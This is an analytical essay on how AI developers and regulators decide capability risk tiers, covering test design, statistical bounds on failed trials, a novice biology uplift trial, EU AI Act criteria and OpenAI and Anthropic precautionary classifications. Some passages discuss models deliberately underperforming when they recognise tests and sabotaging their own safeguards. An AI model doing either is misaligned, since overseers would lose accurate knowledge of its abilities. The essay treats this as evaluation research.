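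If a model fails an easy test, that can rule a capability out, because the test measures something necessary for the harm. Only a hard test can rule a capability in, because it measures something close to sufficient for the harm. Failing a hard test can also help rule a capability out, but only if the test was large enough and the participants got the most out of the model.

Developers would ideally move from easy tests to hard ones as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that begins with comparisons between models, moves to tests of specific "bottleneck" skills and ends with simulations of whole threats. A bottleneck test takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. Simulations take much longer, so easy tests can stop being useful well before a developer has results from hard ones.

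A benchmark is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer helps to tell them apart. A test can stop being useful for deciding a tier even earlier, once models easily clear the cut-off. Opus 5, for example, scored more than twice the expert average on VCT. This is how a developer ends up in the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described. Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming or uplift trials on Opus 5, reasoning that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. When the easy tests are saturated and there are no hard ones, the tier decision rests on judgement alone.

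Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place dangers on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. Let *y\** be the threshold, *y* the model's true level and *r(u)* the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*. The probability that the tests detect a crossing is

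1 − exp(−∫ *r(u)* d*u*), with the integral running from *y\** to *y*.

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5 per unit and the model is two units past the threshold. The integral is 1, and the tests detect the crossing about 63% of the time. If no tests are sensitive above the threshold, the integral and the chance of detection are both 0, no matter how far past the threshold the model is, and adding more easy tests would not help.

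In this mathematical model, tests can underestimate danger but never overestimate it, whereas real tests can raise false alarms. The model also puts all dangers on one scale, which real dangers do not fit. Still, the result explains why a developer should start building hard tests before it needs them. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

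### Three assumptions

A low score is reassuring only if the three assumptions in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) hold. The developer's threat models must cover every relevant route to harm. The proxy tasks must be valid, so that a model that fails them could not do the dangerous task. And the elicitation must be good enough to reveal what the model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers may be able to defend all three when the danger is misuse by people. Experts can study the routes attackers would find, though this is harder when the attacker is a state. Testers can also have better access than attackers. For example, they can use a version of the model that never refuses, while the public gets only a monitored product.

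They are much more pessimistic about models that might cause harm on their own. Such a model could find a route to harm that no person had thought of, or succeed without the skills that the proxy task requires. It could also deliberately underperform. Because no human attacker sets a limit on how much elicitation is enough, testers would have to get close to the model's maximum capability, and it is unclear how they would know they had.

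Testing for early warning signs also assumes that the signs will appear before the danger does, and early enough for someone to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can predict how long the gap between the two will be, or even whether there will be one. If they are right, a cut-off set somewhat below the dangerous level helps only when abilities grow gradually.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers should have to publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and that development should halt if the defence is inadequate. At present, a developer can leave an assumption unstated, and a critic has to find it and show that it is false. The proposal would shift the burden of proof to the developer. This could lead to development being halted, because Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions can't be justified yet.

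Developers have since been fairly open about the limits of their proxies. Anthropic wrote that it was not confident that differences between models on the DNA-screening test would carry over to real attempts at evasion. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that experts may identify the wrong bottleneck, and that an attacker could combine two models whose strengths make up for each other's weaknesses. These statements acknowledge the assumption that the proxies are valid but don't fully defend it.

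Anthropic publishes enough detail about its elicitation for outsiders to challenge it. In the RNA design test, human participants had two to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The LessWrong reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and they suspected that the model could have done better with more. They asked Anthropic to raise the limit, show how the score changed with more computing or justify its choice. Showing that the score levelled off as computing increased would be much better evidence of adequate elicitation than a single score.

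The assumption that threat models are complete seems the least well defended, as SaferAI's finding about unidentified risks suggests. Even a known risk may be only partly covered. Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons on Opus 5, although it kept monitoring and blocking in place. Disclosing this gap was useful, but it does not show that the gap is harmless. At the time of the LessWrong review, Anthropic also had not disclosed any outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks.

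### What thirty failures prove

Even if all three assumptions hold, the developer still has to deal with chance. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, gives it a proxy task thirty times and it fails every time. If Heron's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of thirty failures is (1 − *p*)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

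*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

If the true success rate were above 9.5%, thirty failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. By this standard, the developer has ruled out a success rate of 10% but not one of 5%. To rule out a rate of 1%, it would need 299 failures in a row.

Even a 9.5% success rate would give an attacker who can try ten times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most in cyberattacks, where another attempt may cost a few dollars, and less in a laboratory, where it may take weeks.

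Developers often run far fewer than thirty attempts. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at the RNA design test and scored them on a scale rather than as pass or fail. On a pass-or-fail task, eight failures would leave an upper bound of about 31% on the model's true success rate.

The formula is also valid only if the attempts are independent. If Heron fails because it lacks one fact, it will fail all thirty times for the same reason, yet it might do well on a slightly different task. So thirty runs of one task are good evidence about that task but much weaker evidence about the threat it represents.

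Above all, the bound covers only the elicitation that the developer tried, with its particular prompt, tools and amount of computing. Suppose the developer ran the test without letting Heron search scientific papers. A user who adds a search tool might get a success rate of 50% without contradicting any of the thirty results. Another 269 failures would tighten the bound for the original set-up, but the developer would learn nothing more about Heron with a search tool.

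The same problem arises if a model can tell it is being tested. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a model that recognises an uplift trial may underperform in it, so a dip in the results for Claude Opus 4.6 might reflect poor elicitation. More attempts would not fix this either, because the model could underperform in all of them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless.

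The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received only safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

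The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not rule out that AI cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the trial produced only nine successes in total. With so few, it had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

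Other results looked better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main endpoint. But it is probably the better guide to the size of the effect, because the main endpoint is based on only nine successes.

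Suppose a threshold is a doubling of novices' success rate, and the standard of proof is 95% confidence. The confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates with and without AI includes both 1 and 2, so whoever has the burden of proof would fail to meet it. Someone who had to prove that AI helps novices at all could not do so, and neither could a developer that had to prove that AI does not double their success rate.

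As with Heron's trial, a weaker standard would change this. Under "more likely than not", the 85.5% probability would be enough to establish some uplift. The developer would also have ruled out a doubling, because its probability is only about 13%. That figure is a rough calculation that assumes the logarithm of the effect follows a bell curve.

The trial tested mid-2025 models, and participants may not have used them well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the trial is weaker evidence about a current model than its interval suggests.

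Some definitions of uplift also implicitly settle who has the burden of proof. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) interprets companies' frameworks as requiring "material" uplift, which is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Under this definition, a trial too small to detect a doubling will usually find no material uplift, so the less a developer spends on the trial, the more likely its model is to stay in the lower tier. If the developer instead had to show that the top of the confidence interval was below the limit, a small trial would count against the developer.

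Putting a number on "material" would help, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for not doing so. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests that regulators require a review whenever uplift exceeds a preset ratio. The rule would also have to specify whether the ratio applies to the estimate or to the upper end of its interval. If the limit were 2, the estimate of 1.42 would not trigger a review, but the upper end, 2.62, would.

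A larger trial could make the choice matter less. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need between 350 and 400 people in each group, about five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

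## What else counts in the decision, and can safeguards lower a tier?

A model's danger depends on what it can do, which test scores measure, but also on who uses it, what tools it has, how it tends to behave and what protections surround it. Companies and lawmakers have listed these other factors, but they rarely say how much each one counts.

### Lists without weights

OpenAI applies its list of five criteria before it tests a model, when it chooses which dangers will have tiers. A danger must meet all five, so the criteria need no weights. This makes it easier to leave a danger out than to include it, because failing one criterion is enough to exclude it. OpenAI itself judges whether a danger meets each criterion.

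OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion when the company dropped that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor for violations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons unpersuasive. The blogger conceded that much of the problem needs a response from society as a whole, but OpenAI's 2023 definition of Critical persuasion covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly do severe harm, so the objection seems strong for the top of the old scale. It is weaker for "medium", which meant that a model was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece.

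OpenAI also has "research categories", which it studies without giving them tiers. They include a model's ability and tendency to underperform in tests and to undermine its own safeguards. Findings in these categories can still affect a release. If OpenAI finds that a High model tends to sabotage its safeguards, the model stays in the same tier, but the company must show that the safeguards would withstand that sabotage.

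The EU's AI Act has a single higher tier, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, can place a model in this tier after considering seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Under the current text of *Article 51*, the Commission decides "having regard to" these criteria, and *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes an "overall assessment". Neither gives weights for the criteria. The Commission's answers to common questions add that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", so one criterion may be enough. Training compute has a special role, because using more than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut.

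Two of the seven criteria are based on the number of users, so a model's reach can help put it in the higher tier. None of the seven concerns safeguards, so adding even an excellent misuse filter doesn't change whether a model meets them.

The longest list is in the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code names 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (how a model tends to behave) and 13 affordances and other circumstances, such as the tools the model can use and how its developer releases it.

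| List | What counts | Who weighs it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger | Plausible; measurable; severe; "net new" compared with the tools of 2021; immediate or impossible to remedy | OpenAI |
| Annex XIII | Number of parameters (weights); quality or size of the training data; training compute; types of input and output; capabilities, including autonomy and tools; business users; end users | European Commission |
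| EU code: capabilities | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other weapons; serious infringement of rights; manipulation and deception; autonomy; learning new tasks; long-range planning; reasoning about itself; evading oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; handling several kinds of data; using tools; controlling physical systems | The developer |
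| EU code: propensities | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities harmfully; making things up; discriminatory bias; unreliability; lawlessness; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; colluding with other AI; poor coordination or conflict with other AI | The developer |
| EU code: affordances and other sources | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; release strategy; human oversight; how easily attackers can remove guardrails; exposure to theft or leaks; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; how vulnerable the surroundings are; lack of transparency; interactions with other AI; unsuitable uses | The developer |

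The code assigns no weights to the items on its list, which is explicitly incomplete. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, developers must look beyond capabilities when they identify risks. But a developer must define its tiers by capabilities, and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. It must then justify to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, how its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

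Suppose a Commission official has to compare a model with moderate abilities and 40 million users to a much more capable model with only 200 carefully chosen users. Annex XIII does not settle which one matters more, so two careful officials could reach opposite answers without misreading the law.

Fixed weights would make the decision easier to predict and to challenge. But they would also let a developer design a model to score just below the threshold, and nobody has good evidence for what the weights should be. Judgement therefore seems unavoidable for now, but it gives a lot of power to whoever weighs the evidence. OpenAI likewise bases its determinations on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so an outsider who disagrees has no calculation to check for errors.

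### Scoring a model before and after safeguards

Whether safeguards can lower a tier depends on what the tier measures. OpenAI's 2023 framework scored each model without safeguards and again with them, and allowed release only if the second score was "medium" or below. In the weapons category, "high" included giving people with basic training enough help to create a threat, while "medium" meant helping existing experts. A model that scored "high" without safeguards could therefore be released if its safeguards kept that help from people with only basic training.

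In 2025, OpenAI stopped giving models a second score based on repeating the capability tests with safeguards in place, a method it called "flawed". It now sets the tier by testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and safeguards don't change the result. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each one, how well it works and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient.

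Suppose that Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, gives useful answers to 80 out of 100 dangerous questions without safeguards. Its developer adds a filter that blocks 95% of those answers, which leaves 4 out of 100. Under the 2023 rules, Heron might drop from "high" to "medium" with the filter, and the developer could then release it. Under the 2025 rules, Heron stays High even with the filter, and the developer can release it only if the Safeguards Report is convincing.

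The second score, 4 out of 100, comes from asking each question once, but an attacker can reword a question and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, twenty attempts at a question Heron can answer give the attacker a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The second score can also make safeguards look weaker than they are. If the developer bans any account after three blocked requests, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 14% per account, but an ordinary benchmark would never trigger the ban. Heron's safety then depends on how easily attackers can open new accounts, which a capability test does not measure. Under the 2023 framework, testers were supposed to look for the worst known case with safeguards on, so a diligent team might have tried rewording the questions, but it would still have had to reduce its findings to one grade.

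A score measured with safeguards in place, like xAI's score for restricted questions, doesn't show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or refuses to share it. The 2025 tier reflects the model's underlying ability, but a High model gets the same label whether its safeguards are excellent or weak. To tell the difference, a reader needs the evidence about safeguards, which OpenAI may summarise or redact when it publishes.

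Fortune reported the 2025 change as a loosening, because OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models. Part of the change is only in the labels, since the developer could have released Heron under either version. But the 2023 version set safeguards a fixed target, which was to bring the model down to "medium". Now they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that AI Lab Watch called "super vague". OpenAI had good reasons to drop the second score, but doing so also removed a clear release rule.

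Samwald and colleagues ask developers to report the risk with safeguards in place alongside the risk from the model at its full ability. Caputo and colleagues go further and would let some safeguards move a system into a lower tier. They define tiers by expected harm, so a safeguard that makes harm less likely should change the tier, though it shouldn't change a tier that measures ability.

### Does a tier belong to a model or to a deployment?

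OpenAI in effect assigns a tier to the model but approves a deployment, which is one particular way of making the model available, such as a chat product or a service for programmers. If OpenAI lets customers train a model further, releases the weights or adds significant features, it must check whether its earlier reports still apply. The evidence about safeguards may no longer be relevant, even if the weights are unchanged.

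OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to find and exploit security flaws. It rated the model Critical in cybersecurity but released it to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026, as CNA reported. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. OpenAI had also placed GPT-6 Astra in the Critical tier, but it gave the two models different safeguards. A central safeguard for GPT-6 Cyber is the choice of customers.

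The 2023 framework would have been awkward to apply to this release. OpenAI would have needed to lower the model's score to "medium", but a model designed to exploit flaws would presumably do very well on any cyber test. OpenAI could have argued that restricting access to trusted parties was enough, since it counted that as a possible safeguard. But no test of the model can show whether its customers are trustworthy, so the score would have been a judgement about those customers.

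The release also raises the question of whether benefits should count. According to OpenAI, its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. OpenAI also said the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the ability that puts the model in a high tier is also the reason to release it. Caputo and colleagues think benefits could sometimes outweigh an increase in risk, but they first want better ways to measure those benefits. These benefits are a reason to give defenders access to the model, but they don't make it less capable.

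Anthropic, too, has released versions with different safeguards, called Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If the two have the same underlying abilities, a determination that Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold for novel weapons should also hold for Fable 5.1. Evidence about safeguards doesn't carry over, because a filter that works well in one version doesn't protect users of a version without it.

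The EU code uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the risk, which guards against a developer assessing only its most restricted version. Samwald and colleagues say these include the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use.

Tiers based on deployment are hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If Heron's developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filter on the company's servers and train away the refusals, and nobody can ban them. The number of useful answers out of 100 rises from 4 back to 80, so the score before safeguards is the one that matters. OpenAI therefore considers it appropriate to include further training in its tests when it plans to release a model's weights.

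Some safeguards hold up better after a model's weights are released because they remove the ability itself. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or train a model to lose specific knowledge. This can lower even a tier based purely on capability, as long as users can't easily restore the knowledge. The developer needs to establish that they can't before release, because it can withdraw a chat product but can't recall every copy of the weights.

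It seems better to assign the tier to the model and state separately which deployments have passed, because a thief can take the model without the deployment and a company can change a deployment overnight. There is still a reasonable case for basing tiers on deployments, since, as Caputo and colleagues argue, the threat depends on users' abilities and the surrounding environment as well as on the model. Heron's developer could publish both the tier and the approvals: "High; approved for chat; not approved for further training by customers". That would have exposed the earlier mistake, when the developer relied on tests of one route to approve both.

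### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A developer may admit that its model could help an attacker but argue that the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. This is an argument about marginal risk, which CSIS describes as the additional risk a model creates compared with the tools an actor already has. Marginal risk is worth considering, but the estimate depends heavily on which existing tools are used as the baseline.

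Suppose 10% of novices complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 30% with a rival's existing model and 35% with Heron. Heron's uplift is 25 percentage points over the 2021 tools and 5 points over the rival's model. If the threshold is 20 points, Heron crosses it only when the baseline is the 2021 tools.

A baseline that moves with the market can also drift upwards. If each new model adds five points to novices' success rate, and every developer compares its model with the last one released, nobody finds an uplift above five points. After six releases, the success rate has risen from 10% to 40%. The fourth release would have reached the threshold against a fixed baseline of 10%. This drift can happen without any dishonesty, even when each company releases only one or two of the models. It is one reason to take seriously Caputo and colleagues' warning that society bears the risk from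 all companies together, while each company manages only its own.

The fixed 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biological and chemical High tier avoids this drift, but it becomes less realistic every year, and control groups whose members have never relied on AI are increasingly hard to find. If a free model already gives attackers the same help as Heron, keeping Heron off the market may protect very few people. Meta's 2025 framework is more exposed to drift because its Critical tier is for models that "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and a model no longer does so once a rival releases an equally dangerous one.

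The EU code uses moving baselines in two places. The first is in its security requirements, which exempt a model if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This makes sense, since a thief would have little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But the exemption widens whenever someone publishes a more capable open-weight model, even if publishing it was a mistake.

The second comparison is with a "safe reference model". A developer can do less testing if its new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. It may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, but these could add up over successive models. The code limits this by requiring that the reference model either completed a full assessment or was on the market before the code was published in July 2025.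 A model that received less testing under this rule therefore does not appear to qualify as the reference for the next one.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

At OpenAI, a rival's release can reduce the safeguards that a model's biological or chemical tier requires, but not the tier itself. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards in any domain, it considers the risk from other companies' models. The 2025 framework also says OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards in a domain if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards.

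OpenAI may weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune summarised the clause as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is somewhat narrower than that, because it allows weaker safeguards but keeps the model in its tier.

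The argument for the clause is that safeguards have drawbacks, such as blocking legitimate researchers. If attackers can get the same help from an unprotected rival, OpenAI's strictest safeguards may prevent very little harm. They could also cause harm by pushing ordinary users towards the less careful company. Without a rule requiring disclosure, a company under this kind of pressure might weaken its safeguards quietly, which would be worse.

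The clause still has serious weaknesses. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a reckless rival at 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be "more protective" than the rival. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent such a drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. A second poorly protected model can also add risk when the first is already available, because attackers could use one to check the other's answers, or switch to the second if the first company fixed its safeguards. OpenAI's normal standard is also vague, so outsiders will struggle to tell when it has required less.

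The requirement to "rigorously confirm" at least puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, since the stronger safeguards stay in place until it can make its case. That case would be hard to make properly. OpenAI can test an open-weight rival with the safeguards removed, but with a closed model it would normally have to rely on the public product and whatever the rival discloses. A rival's boast about its model should not be enough evidence. However, the clause does not require anyone outside OpenAI to check the evidence before OpenAI acts on it, or require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

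## What happens when a developer cannot rule out a higher tier?

A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold still has to choose a tier before release. It can make a precautionary classification, which means treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold, or it can leave the model in the lower tier until someone has better evidence. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did both.

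### Anthropic's affirmative case

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) put the burden of proof on the company. A model could keep its existing safeguards only if Anthropic made an "affirmative case" that the next threshold was "sufficiently far away". Otherwise, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold.

The affirmative case had four parts. Anthropic had to map the likely threats and argue convincingly that it had not missed a substantial one. It needed strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to show that its researchers, given the resources of a realistic attacker, could not get useful enough results from a version without safety training. Finally, it had to informally forecast whether further training and better elicitation would change the results before the next round of tests.

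Anthropic introduced this requirement in October 2024. Under its 2023 policy, a model moved up a tier when it triggered particular tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains in its list of past changes that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Critics objected that the decision now depended on the judgement of two executives instead of a test score. The change made the policy less clear, but it also moved the burden of proof, because a model that triggered no test now moved up unless Anthropic could show that it was far enough below the threshold.

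In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated "a substantial period" in which its models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk. If the stronger safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not do so, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security for the weights was in place.

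### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, without having determined that the model needed them. By then, "ASL-3" referred to a set of safeguards and no longer to a category of models. The threshold that required these safeguards was much like today's CB-1, but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

The most important evidence came from a small trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times. In its threat analysis, Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times an acceptable risk and one of 5 times or more a significant additional risk, so Opus 4 was within the acceptable range.

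Anthropic nevertheless decided that it could not rule out the threshold because the result was too close to it. This seems right for such a small trial. Anthropic reported the control group's average score as 25% plus or minus 13, and an average of 22.5% would have raised the uplift to 2.8 times.

The other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule the capability out and a score above 80% would rule it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. But it beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Red-teamers from Deloitte, a consultancy, found a substantially higher risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

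Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time and kept it in the lower tier. Its uplift was 1.70 times. It scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, both above the 50% cut-off, so those tests did not rule out the capability. Anthropic ruled it out based on all the evidence, including red-teaming that found Sonnet 4 no more helpful than an older model.

Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, quote Anthropic's description of the Opus 4 decision as "precautionary and provisional", and ask how the company reached it and whether the tests behind such decisions measure the real risk. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that when the company couldn't rule out the risk, "we want to bias towards caution". He did not claim to know that the model was dangerous.

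Anthropic had decided to use the stronger safeguards before it had the results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company chose to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them. The main filter added only "moderate compute overhead".

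The decision was provisional because Anthropic could remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. There is no sign that Anthropic removed them. In February 2026, it was still improving the safeguards and had not established whether its models had crossed its thresholds.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI took the same approach on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a product that researches questions online and operates a web browser for the user. The company treated the model as High, which it defines as able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

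OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that ChatGPT agent was somewhat better. Each recent improvement looked minor on its own, but OpenAI believed that enough of them could take a model over the threshold. This is a sensible way to deal with a baseline that drifts upwards.

The test results alone would have supported a case for the lower tier. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It got the best score so far on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models on biology, gave it ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.

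Some of the low scores are weak evidence that the model lacked the ability being tested. During part of SecureBio's testing, the product seemed to change. It began answering after about fifteen seconds of reasoning, without its usual long chain of searches, and scored lower than o3.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help users, especially graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could set even someone with some experience back by months. Since OpenAI's threshold is about novices, the experts' findings did not clearly support either tier.

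Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous, but thought that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some of them for expert review. OpenAI's framework also requires tighter security for a High model. *ChatGPT Agent*, an online critique, noted that OpenAI did not say whether that security was in place, and that outsiders could hardly check a claim that it was.

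OpenAI applied the precaution only to biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3, and OpenAI placed it below High without citing uncertainty.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it classified gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry, using almost the same words as before. It still had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that tier. A precautionary classification tends to last, because a developer that has moved one model up out of doubt would need a new argument to put a stronger successor in a lower tier.

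### Cybersecurity, from High to Critical

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI has since strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch.

Six months later, OpenAI tested Astra internally over a few days and concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out capabilities at the Critical tier. It announced this the next day and paused some of its internal work on Astra.

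OpenAI then collected more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the score was hard to interpret because Astra might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

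Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, 25 days after announcing its doubt.

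This is the only case here in which a developer moved a model to a higher tier because of doubt and then reported evidence that settled the question. The evidence was much stronger than anything OpenAI had for ChatGPT agent. It still left room for judgement, because the threshold requires exploits in "many" well-defended systems and OpenAI described only a few. Cyber tests are easier to make realistic than biological ones, because a tester can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer but can't let a novice make a real pathogen.

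OpenAI announced the designation together with its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would have made the designation as soon if the safeguards had been less ready.

### Doubt that left the tier unchanged

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model reached the first threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic assessed Opus 4 in May 2025 and was confident that the model could not. Opus 4 passed one early-warning test, on removing near-duplicates from a file, but every researcher in an internal survey agreed that it did not meet the threshold.

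By 10 February 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

This is difficult to reconcile with the rule in force at the time, which required Anthropic to show that Opus 4.6 was sufficiently far below the threshold, not just that it was probably below it. A showing based on judgements that the company itself found too subjective seems weak. Anthropic could correctly reply that the policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what was sufficient, but that also means the same two people could relax the standard without changing the policy's wording.

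Anthropic responded to the doubt by publishing a Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. For a model over the threshold, the policy required an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The report addressed some of the same issues, so Anthropic did much of the work that the higher tier required while keeping the model in the lower one.

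In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In version 3.0, Anthropic defined this threshold as significant help with weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. A model that helps a well-funded team make a known weapon faster would not meet that definition.

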